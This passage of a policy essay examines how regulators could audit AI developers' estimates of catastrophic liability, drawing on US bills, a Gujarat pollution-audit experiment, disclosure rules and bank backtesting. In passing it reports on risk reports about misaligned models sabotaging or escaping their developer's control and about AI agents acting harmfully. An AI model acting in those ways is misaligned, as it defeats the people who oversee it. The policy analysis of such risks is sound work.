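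The log may be incomplete. An auditor can check this by picking customer complaints and security alerts at random and seeing whether the serious ones were logged. The auditor can't find missing incidents by starting from the log.

The FRONTIER Act would give much of this access to the largest developers' auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that the government licenses to assess how a developer manages risk. On request, a developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect business secrets. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

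A wider group of developers would need a simpler yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage catastrophic risk. For that audit, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, since a leaked file on how to defeat a model's safeguards could be dangerous. But an auditor that can't take data away needs enough time and computing power on site to rerun the tests.

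### What an audit of safety procedures leaves unchecked

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates two kinds of check in its plan for federal AI law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. "Compliance assurance" covers whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and "adequacy assurance" covers whether that framework meets minimum federal standards. ARI would let private verifiers help with the first but would always leave the second to the government, because it informs decisions about future rules.

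A developer could pass both checks and still file a liability estimate that was far too low. It might run every test it had promised, respond to the results as its framework required, and meet every federal standard. Those steps would not establish how often serious groups try to attack power grids, how much damage a blackout does, or what share of the damages a court would make the developer pay. Two developers with identical safety procedures could also have very different liabilities if one had a hundred times as many customers.

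A careless developer could also file an honest, high estimate and pass an audit of the figure. An audit of the estimate therefore can't replace a safety audit, though the two could share evidence. ARI wants examiners to test the models and inspect the developer's practices, because tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer didn't respond, and inspections can show that the developer never ran a test. An auditor of the estimate would need both kinds of information.

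### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The system's formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that broke the limits risked a fine or closure.

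A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that reported paying anything paid about $480 on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half in the new system for two years. The other half continued as before. The new system differed in four ways:

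- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
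- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the auditors, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

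| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some false reporting remained, as shown by a cluster of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

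Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole result. It is also hard to blame incompetence, since these firms evidently could report high readings.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 0.5% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.14 standard deviations.

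The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, one with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work even if somebody occasionally checks its readings. In response to the experiment, Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

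### How much of this would work for AI

An auditor of an AI developer also produces some measurements that another team could repeat, such as how often testers get past a safeguard, how many incidents the log should contain, and how many people use a model. A regulator could hire a second team to repeat a random 20% of these measurements. If the auditor had falsified five results, the second team would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them, so falsifying results would be a serious risk for an auditor with a valuable licence.

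Auditors arranged their visits to the factories in advance, so a plant could prepare by turning on its pollution controls for the day. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a model with stricter safeguards than the one its customers use. The second team should therefore test the customer version, through ordinary accounts and without notice.

However, nobody can check an estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic by taking a second measurement. If the regulator instead paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have an incentive to give the answer they expected from the other. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore makes sense only for the parts of the estimate that someone can measure.

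Far more money is also at stake than in Gujarat, where the best-paid auditors earned $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. An AI developer that stood to save $1.4 billion a year could reward a helpful auditor with consulting contracts or offer the auditor's staff well-paid jobs. Random assignment makes such deals harder to arrange in advance but doesn't prevent them. ARI would restrict staff moves between developers and the organisations that examine them, and a rule could also ban auditors from doing other work for developers.

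There may also be few auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas ARI says no healthy market of AI verifiers exists yet. Assigning auditors would still help if there were only two or three, because the developer couldn't dismiss one for giving an unwelcome answer. But a regulator with so few auditors might hesitate to disqualify any of them.

### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

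Most current proposals would let the developer choose its verifier. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped for the best rating, which pressured agencies to be lenient to win their business. Weil expects AI developers to do the same. He thinks competition among verifiers, which is meant to improve their work, would instead reward the most lenient.

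Research on credit ratings supports part of this comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Customers won't necessarily correct this problem for AI. Weil notes that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, but buyers want an honest test because they are usually the ones a product might hurt. Much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never used the system.

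Supporters of private verification reply that the government would license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that grade too leniently. Weil answers that this would require a public body able to second-guess technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful firms. He argues that a government able to create such a body would have much less reason to hire private verifiers.

The Gujarat results support Weil on one point and his opponents on another. Auditors there already had to rotate and risked losing their certification, yet 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The regulator barely reviewed their reports, so the threat of losing certification had little effect. For that threat to work, somebody has to check the auditors' work. Under the new system, checkers repeated only a fifth of the readings, which took far less effort than auditing every plant again. ARI expects that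 the government could maintain enough expertise but not enough staff to examine every developer and every type of risk continuously. A small, capable public team that rechecks samples of private audits might be affordable even if a complete public audit isn't.

The threat of losing a licence is weakest for rare events. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But suppose an IVO accepts 0.067% as the yearly chance of a grid attack when the true figure is 0.2%. There is a 98% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, so the IVO would probably keep its licence and its client. The bill also requires revocation when an IVO departs from its approved methods in a way that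 seriously impairs its work. This second ground would probably matter more, because a regulator can discover such a departure without waiting for a disaster.

The IVO would risk little else, because under the bill people harmed in a catastrophe couldn't sue it unless they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An ordinary careless mistake wouldn't qualify. One argument for some protection is that a small firm might refuse work that could expose it to a $30 billion lawsuit, and it couldn't pay such a judgment anyway. ARI would allow limited protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but would reduce it once private verifiers do most of this examination.

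### Separating the auditor from the developer's money

Several measures forbid a developer from paying an auditor more for a favourable result, but they leave in place a larger incentive, which is the auditor's wish to be rehired. If an auditor earns $20 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, an unwelcome report puts $80 million of future fees at risk, even if this year's fee is fixed.

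ARI also proposes that developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and that the fund pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and both verifiers and government examiners would have to rotate.

Each of these measures has limits. If five developers provided all of a verifier's work in equal amounts, each would account for 20% of its revenue, so a cap below 20% would be impossible to meet. ARI would therefore adjust the cap to the size of the market. Rotation regularly brings in a new auditor to review old assumptions, but the new auditor must first learn how the developer's systems work. Replacing the lead auditor more often than the whole team would partly solve this, because some people on the team would still remember last year's promises.

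ARI also wants two examinations for each type of risk. At first the government would conduct them all. Once there were enough qualified private verifiers, the developer would choose one to do one examination and the government would do the other. Eventually the government could assign its examination to another private verifier. A marked difference between the two reports would trigger a review.

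Using two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, could work well for a liability estimate. Suppose the developer's verifier puts the chance of a power grid attack at 0.07% and the government's puts it at 0.2%. If the rule used the higher figure until a review resolved the difference, the developer would gain nothing in the meantime by choosing a lenient verifier. However, an honest overestimate by either verifier would increase the insurance or safety funds required. A second verifier also wouldn't help if both relied on the same flawed test.

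### What current laws and bills would verify

None of the main AI verification measures appears to require a check of how much money a developer might owe.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an independent audit of the estimate. Its yearly compliance audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. Each of the largest developers would also hire an IVO, which would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable report. The department could order another assessment at any time to reproduce the findings, and the GAO would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

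But the IVO would apply the bill's comparison of benefits and risks, which is a poor test of a liability estimate. If a model produces $50 billion of benefits a year, it passes easily whether its expected catastrophic loss is $200 million or $1.1 billion, so the IVO doesn't need to find out which figure is right. The benefits also go largely to the developer and its customers, while the security is meant to compensate victims. A model whose benefits far exceed its risks can still leave its developer owing far more than the company can pay.

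The bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require a precise figure for the loss either. It covers specified incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. An IVO could therefore correctly identify losses of $2 billion, $30 billion and $1 trillion as catastrophic without estimating their size.

The bill's penalties may also be too small to deter false estimates. Developers that broke the verification rules would pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. If the same penalty applied to a false liability estimate that stayed on file for a year, the developer would pay at most $365 million, about a quarter of what it saved.

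A draft bill from Anthropic would also rely on outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on October 2026 reporting by Politico and Reuters, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have 72 hours to report it. A 0.2% yearly chance of a grid attack probably wouldn't count as imminent, though it would greatly affect the financial security required. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

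Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in spring 2026. Weil reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and that certification would help a company defend itself in court without giving it full immunity. The certificate is therefore worth money to the developer, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient verifier. Certification could also lower the liability estimate directly, because a certified developer could argue that it was less likely to lose a lawsuit.

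California's SB 813 became law in 2026, although Weil wrote in July of that year that the bill had failed. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and the heading of the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives September 9 as the date the governor approved it.

The law is much weaker than the version Weil criticised. Under an early draft, courts hearing lawsuits over injury or property damage would have begun by presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The official summary of the final law mentions neither this presumption nor any duty for developers to hire a verifier. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating IVOs, with help from working groups. Each IVO must then report yearly to the agency and the legislature.

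An intermediate draft would have taken effect only if a companion bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, also passed, but the final summary doesn't include that condition. According to a California Assembly analysis, another earlier version covered audits of whether an AI system complied with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Neither type of review would necessarily have involved an estimate of what the developer could owe.

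These measures could still provide a way to audit the estimate. California's working groups will help identify standards, which could include one for liability estimates. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for what an IVO assesses, and Weil thinks that linking its verifiers to compulsory insurance would require only an amendment. That amendment would also need to change who picks the verifier, because a favourable opinion on the estimate could be worth more than a billion dollars a year to the developer.

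## What developers must disclose about their estimates

An auditor has limited time and specialists, but if the developer must also disclose its estimate, many other people can look for mistakes in it. For instance, an engineer who runs a power grid might notice that the developer assumed a two-day blackout when damaged equipment would take months to replace. Developers may also estimate more honestly when outsiders know more, as Plosser and Santos's results for publicly listed borrowers suggest.

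Disclosure also lets outsiders compare developers and ask why one figure is far below the rest. But once filings are public, other developers might copy the method that produced the lowest figure. A regulator could collect every filing before publishing any, though this would fully work only in the first year, because after that developers could copy from earlier filings.

### Comparing what one company tells different audiences

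A developer wants a low figure in the filing that sets its required security. It also wants to look safe to insurers, although an insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the application was misleading. But a company selling shares has a reason to disclose dangers, because investors can sue over one it failed to mention. If a developer describes a serious danger to investors and leaves it out of its liability estimate, the regulator should ask it to explain the omission.

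Anthropic's public documents show how hard this comparison is today. In August 2026, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "low". In its share-sale filing that autumn, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported. The company also said in the filing that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

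These statements don't contradict each other, because the share filing lists things that could happen and the August rating concerns how likely one of them is. Readers disagree about whether the filing is frank. A business professor told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety, whereas thezvi argues that the filing downplays the danger quite a lot. Anthropic also warns that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, but gives no figure for the loss. A regulator could find real contradictions only if the company had to give a yearly probability and a loss for the same scenarios in both the filing and the rating.

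### What a useful filing would contain

The table uses the earlier example of a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid.

| Part of the filing | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Computer outage, grid attack, epidemic | Everyone, minus details that would help an attacker |
| Probabilities | 0.2% a year for the grid attack, from stages of 20%, 10% and 10% | Everyone for the total, the regulator alone for how testers beat the safeguards |
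| Ranges | 0.07% to 0.36% | Everyone |
| Harm values | $10 million per death, $40 billion of damage | Everyone |
| Share of the harm the developer expects to owe | Half | The regulator alone, since it reveals legal strategy |
| Exclusions | No scenario for a model that escapes its developer's control | Everyone |
| Changes since the last filing | Grid attack cut from 0.3% after new safeguard tests | Everyone, unless a weakness is still unfixed |
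| Dissenting staff views | Two of six assessors put the grid attack at 0.5% | Everyone for the figures, the regulator alone for the names |

The developer should file every estimate its staff produced for a scenario, including those it rejected. For instance, BP allegedly had several higher estimates for its oil spill when it gave investors a low one. Even without knowing the true probability of a grid attack, a reviewer could establish that a developer had a higher estimate and left it out.

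Anthropic set a partial precedent for publishing disagreement when it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The report concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Developers could record changes as METR did when it updated a later review, by publishing both versions with an appendix explaining the differences.

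If part of the filing is secret, the developer could hide an embarrassing assumption by calling it a security risk. Anthropic redacts text from its public risk reports if publishing it would help people misuse the models, or if the text is commercially sensitive and the public benefit of publishing it wouldn't justify the harm. It asks the internal and external reviewers who see the full text whether the redactions are appropriate. A regulator could use the same check, preferably with reviewers the developer didn't choose.

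The most important number may still be confidential. In the grid example, the required financial security depends heavily on how often attackers get past the safeguards, and the evidence for that rate could help an attacker. Public disclosure is therefore better for exposing missing scenarios and implausible harm values, while an auditor should check the safeguard figures.

### What developers already have to report

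The closest existing duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose main requirements apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

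The law doesn't require any of these summaries to include a probability or a sum of money. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the harm a developer might be liable for. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

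Of the three disasters in the example, only the epidemic clearly falls under SB 53. A computer outage caused by an ordinary flaw and a grid attack that people direct with the model's help probably don't. So a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without mentioning the scenario that sets its required security under the percentile rule.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents count only if somebody is hurt, so the state won't hear about many near misses that could help test an estimate. The reports are exempt from public records law and the state's yearly summary will be anonymised, so the public won't be able to tell which developer had which incident.

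New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office access on request to developers' internal documents on models that pose "systemic" risks. These documents cover evaluation methods, tests by simulated attackers and system design. Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, which is meant to define categories of risk and measures against them. Shared categories would help developers draw up comparable lists of scenarios, but they wouldn't establish what damages a court would award.

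Victims may never see the European documents. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have given people who sued over high-risk AI systems a right to relevant records, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Turning a current risk report into money

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states in its headings that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also has sections on separate pathways to harm, its own limitations and changes to the company's risk policy. A regulator could use the pathways as a first list of scenarios and the limitations as a list of possible omissions.

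Verbal estimates are much harder to use than numerical ones. Suppose a regulator took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards fail 30% to 50% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.3% to 5%, so the expected loss from a $30 billion disaster would be between $90 million and $1.5 billion. That range isn't a yearly figure, and it assumes that a misaligned model would attempt something catastrophic.

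Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The change shows that the estimated risk rose, but not by how much. If the chance of a $30 billion loss had gone from 0.01% to 0.05% a year, the expected loss would have risen by $12 million and a percentile rule with a 0.1% cutoff might have required nothing extra. If the chance had gone from 0.05% to 0.2%, the same rule might have required billions of dollars more.

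The same report also disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. That number is easier to use because it measures exposure without the safeguard, so any estimate that assumed the filters were always on would need correcting. It doesn't give a probability of harm, which also depends on how often an unfiltered chat gives serious help to a would-be attacker. If that rate was one in a billion, the chance of at least one such chat was about 12%, and if it was one in a trillion, the chance was about 0.01%.

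Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence behind such ratings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support the February claim that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR reached this conclusion even after seeing some non-public material. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but that is weak evidence about a disaster expected once in 500 years.

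No one was required to commission an outside review of the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governance bodies, could have requested one but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). A rule that used such a report to set required insurance or safety funds would need to make outside review mandatory.

### Could good records help the developer in court?

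Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps both regulators and responsible developers. They cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could treat a voluntary AI standard as evidence of reasonable care, even if most developers ignore it.

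One such standard, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think many developers may already be breaching their legal duty because they appear to have no such plan. A developer that could show it had a plan and followed it would be in a better legal position. Kierans and colleagues would strengthen this incentive by capping liability for developers that obtain a federal safety certificate.

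They don't propose an estimate in dollars, but the tugboat reasoning shows how such an estimate could affect a lawsuit. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the grid attack from 0.2% to 0.067%. If the attack would cause $60 billion of harm, the safeguard would prevent an average of $80 million of harm a year. A developer that had filed the 0.2% figure and refused to pay $20 million a year for the safeguard would look careless. If the safeguard cost $300 million a year, the same filing would help the developer defend its refusal.

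A low estimate could therefore help the developer in two ways. If the developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is already 0.067%, a $50 million safeguard that cuts the chance by two-thirds appears to prevent only about $27 million of harm a year. The safeguard then no longer looks worth buying, although it would on the honest figure. The developer also holds less financial security. Documentation helps careful developers only if victims and regulators can challenge the numbers in it.

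The evidence that records reduce legal costs comes mainly from other industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Those are informed opinions, not a comparison of court results. They also cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where operators and officials could follow formal procedures while overlooking information they found uncomfortable. An AI developer could similarly complete every section of a filing without looking hard for its worst risk.

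### Why disclosure might make estimates vaguer

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, because a number can turn out to be wrong, while the state could have trouble proving that the word "low" is false. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the act creates no new liability for harm, but that what developers publish to comply with it may still fall under other laws, such as the one on false advertising. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove as many specific claims as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies also face new lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. A precise internal estimate may seem especially risky to keep as a result.

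Punishing developers whose estimates turn out to be wrong would make this worse. A grid attack probably won't happen for decades whether the yearly chance is 0.2% or 0.067%, so a developer that reported the lower figure would almost always escape punishment, and one that reported the higher figure might look alarmist.

One remedy for vague estimates is to require numbers and base the required security on the top of the developer's range. A developer that files "0.01% to 1%" would then have to post $30 billion of security, so it would gain by finding evidence that narrows the range. But it could also invent a narrow, low range, so it still needs an incentive to report honestly.

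### Protecting honest mistakes without protecting lies

SB 53 has a small safe harbour, which protects developers from penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk if they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions matter because a manager could sincerely believe a low figure after refusing to pay for the study that would have corrected it.

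Even this test might protect most of the understatement seen in the bank studies, because the banks could defend their methods. A stronger rule would protect a developer only if it filed all its internal estimates, explained why it rejected the higher ones, and corrected the filing promptly when new evidence appeared. The developer would then face no penalty if the estimate proved wrong, and the law could stop victims from using the filing alone as proof of negligence. Victims could still use the underlying test results, so a developer couldn't protect a damaging fact by putting it in the filing.

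The penalty for knowingly giving a false estimate should then exceed what the developer saves by it. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The developer in the example saves $1.4 billion a year by understating the grid attack, enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation about every six hours. A more serious threat would be to require the full $30 billion from any developer that concealed a higher estimate, which the regulator could do before a disaster.

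Someone must still discover that a developer has concealed an estimate. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 53 dropped the yearly independent audits that an earlier, vetoed bill would have required. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

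SB 53 gives whistleblowers considerable protection if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't punish these employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on those concerns.

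A liability estimate would involve other people too. An accountant told to use the lowest of six estimates, or a lawyer who sees the estimated chance of losing in court lowered from 50% to 40% without a reason, may not assess safety incidents. They would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A rule on required security should explicitly protect everyone who works on the estimate, including contractors. It should also make concealing a higher internal figure a violation, so that employees can report it without having to prove that the higher figure was right.

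## Testing estimates against outcomes and known answers

A developer that files all its internal estimates may still be wrong in every one. The most direct check is backtesting, or comparing past estimates with what later happened. Banks have to do this for trading losses, but backtesting estimates of AI catastrophes could take thousands of years. A regulator would therefore need indirect tests, such as checking the developer's forecasts of smaller incidents and asking it questions to which the regulator already knows the answers.

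### How the Basel rules test trading models

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets standards that national regulators adopt. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares each day's result with its value at risk. With a 1% chance of an exception each day, an accurate model should produce two or three over 250 trading days, or about a year. The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones, and the zone affects how many times its modelled figure it must hold as capital. (The multiplier of three to four mentioned earlier belongs to an older version of the rules, which measured losses differently.)

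| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as they should be | Chance if they are three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

A single cutoff wouldn't work, given the probabilities that follow from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and accept 44% of models that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. A cutoff of ten would accept nearly all the accurate models, but also 97% of the faulty ones. In the amber zone, the bank therefore faces a higher multiplier but can present more information about its model. In the red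 zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or bans the model.

The higher multiplier is meant to correct for the understatement. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss exceeded 1% of the time is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded 2% of the time. The ratio of 1.70 to 1.50 is also about 1.13.

The bank in the earlier example, whose figure was 20% too low, should have about eight exceptions a year, so it has almost a 90% chance of leaving the green zone. The multiplier for eight exceptions is 1.88, about 25% more than the green zone's 1.50, which almost exactly cancels the saving from the low figure. The Basel Committee warns that larger increases may be necessary if extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve.

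The rules also make the test harder to game. Banks must leave fees and commissions out of the results, although many used to include them. A day with missing data counts as an exception, and the bank has to explain every exception in writing.

A second test uses ordinary daily results, so it doesn't depend on rare losses. Each day, a bank compares the profit or loss that its risk model calculates for a trading desk with the one from its full valuation of the same positions. If the two differ too much over a year, for example because their correlation is below 0.7, the desk must use a standard formula instead of the model. Even on quiet days, this test can reveal that the model omits a source of risk. A regulator could similarly check whether an AI developer's model of misuse gives the right answers for ordinary misuse.

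### How long a catastrophe test would take

Suppose the true yearly chance of the grid attack is 0.2% and the developer declares a third of that, about 0.067%. To see how strongly a record favours one figure over the other, a regulator can divide the record's probability under the first figure by its probability under the second. For *n* developer-years without an attack, the ratio in favour of the lower figure is

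*((1 − 0.00067) / (1 − 0.002))^n ≈ 1.00134^n*

This reaches 20 to 1 when *n* is ln 20 / 0.001335, or about 2,240 developer-years. With five developers, that would take almost 450 years. It would also be misleading evidence, because the higher figure is the true one. (At the true rate, there is only a 1% chance of so long a record without an attack.)

An attack is stronger evidence, but one attack doesn't settle the matter. Its probability is 0.2% under one figure and 0.067% under the other, so it favours the higher figure by only 3 to 1. Seven attacks in 3,500 developer-years, the number expected at the true rate of 0.2%, would favour it by about 20 to 1. Each attack multiplies the odds by 3, giving 2,187 after seven, and the years without an attack divide that by about 106.

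*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert judgment and adjust it as evidence arrives. This is the right way to use such a record, but it can't supply information the record lacks. If a regulator first thought the two figures equally likely, ten years without an attack at any of five developers would raise its confidence in the lower one only from 50% to about 52%.

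### Forecasts of smaller incidents

How well a forecast can be tested depends more on the number of events than on the number of years. If some kind of incident averages seven a year, one typical year favours the true rate by 20 to 1 over a forecast of a third as many. A regulator could therefore require developers to forecast frequent events before each year begins, such as how many users will get past a safeguard to obtain dangerous help, or how often staff will stop an AI agent from doing something harmful.

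This is most useful when the frequent events test a stage of the catastrophe estimate. Suppose evidence from real attempts puts the chance of getting past the safeguards at 10%, so the developer can't lower that figure. To report a third of the 0.2% for the grid attack, it would have to cut the other two stages from 20% and 10% to about 11.5% and 5.8%. Those cuts are harder to defend than smaller cuts to all three stages.

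The developer also largely decides which events are counted. If it forecast 10 near misses and found 30, it could dismiss 20 of them as not serious. The regulator would have to define the events in advance and have an auditor check the log.

Frequent incidents can also become a poor guide to future losses when attackers change their methods. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, despite having built up their own claims records. The insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers in response. They had money at stake and far more incidents to learn from than an AI developer has for a grid attack.

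### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Much of a liability estimate comes from experts, and a regulator can test them without waiting for a disaster. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method for this that people have used for nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. It has four steps:

1. Analysts write "calibration questions" from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts know them or soon will.
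2. For each question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
3. The analysts score how well the answers fit those percentages and how narrow the ranges are, and multiply the two scores.
4. They combine the experts' answers to the real questions, giving more weight to those with higher scores and often none to those with poor accuracy.

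For example, an expert's range from low to high should contain nine out of ten answers. If four of the ten fall outside, the chance of doing that badly through luck alone is only 1.3%, so the analysts have good reason to doubt the expert's other ranges. (The full test also considers how many answers fall on each side of the middle value.)

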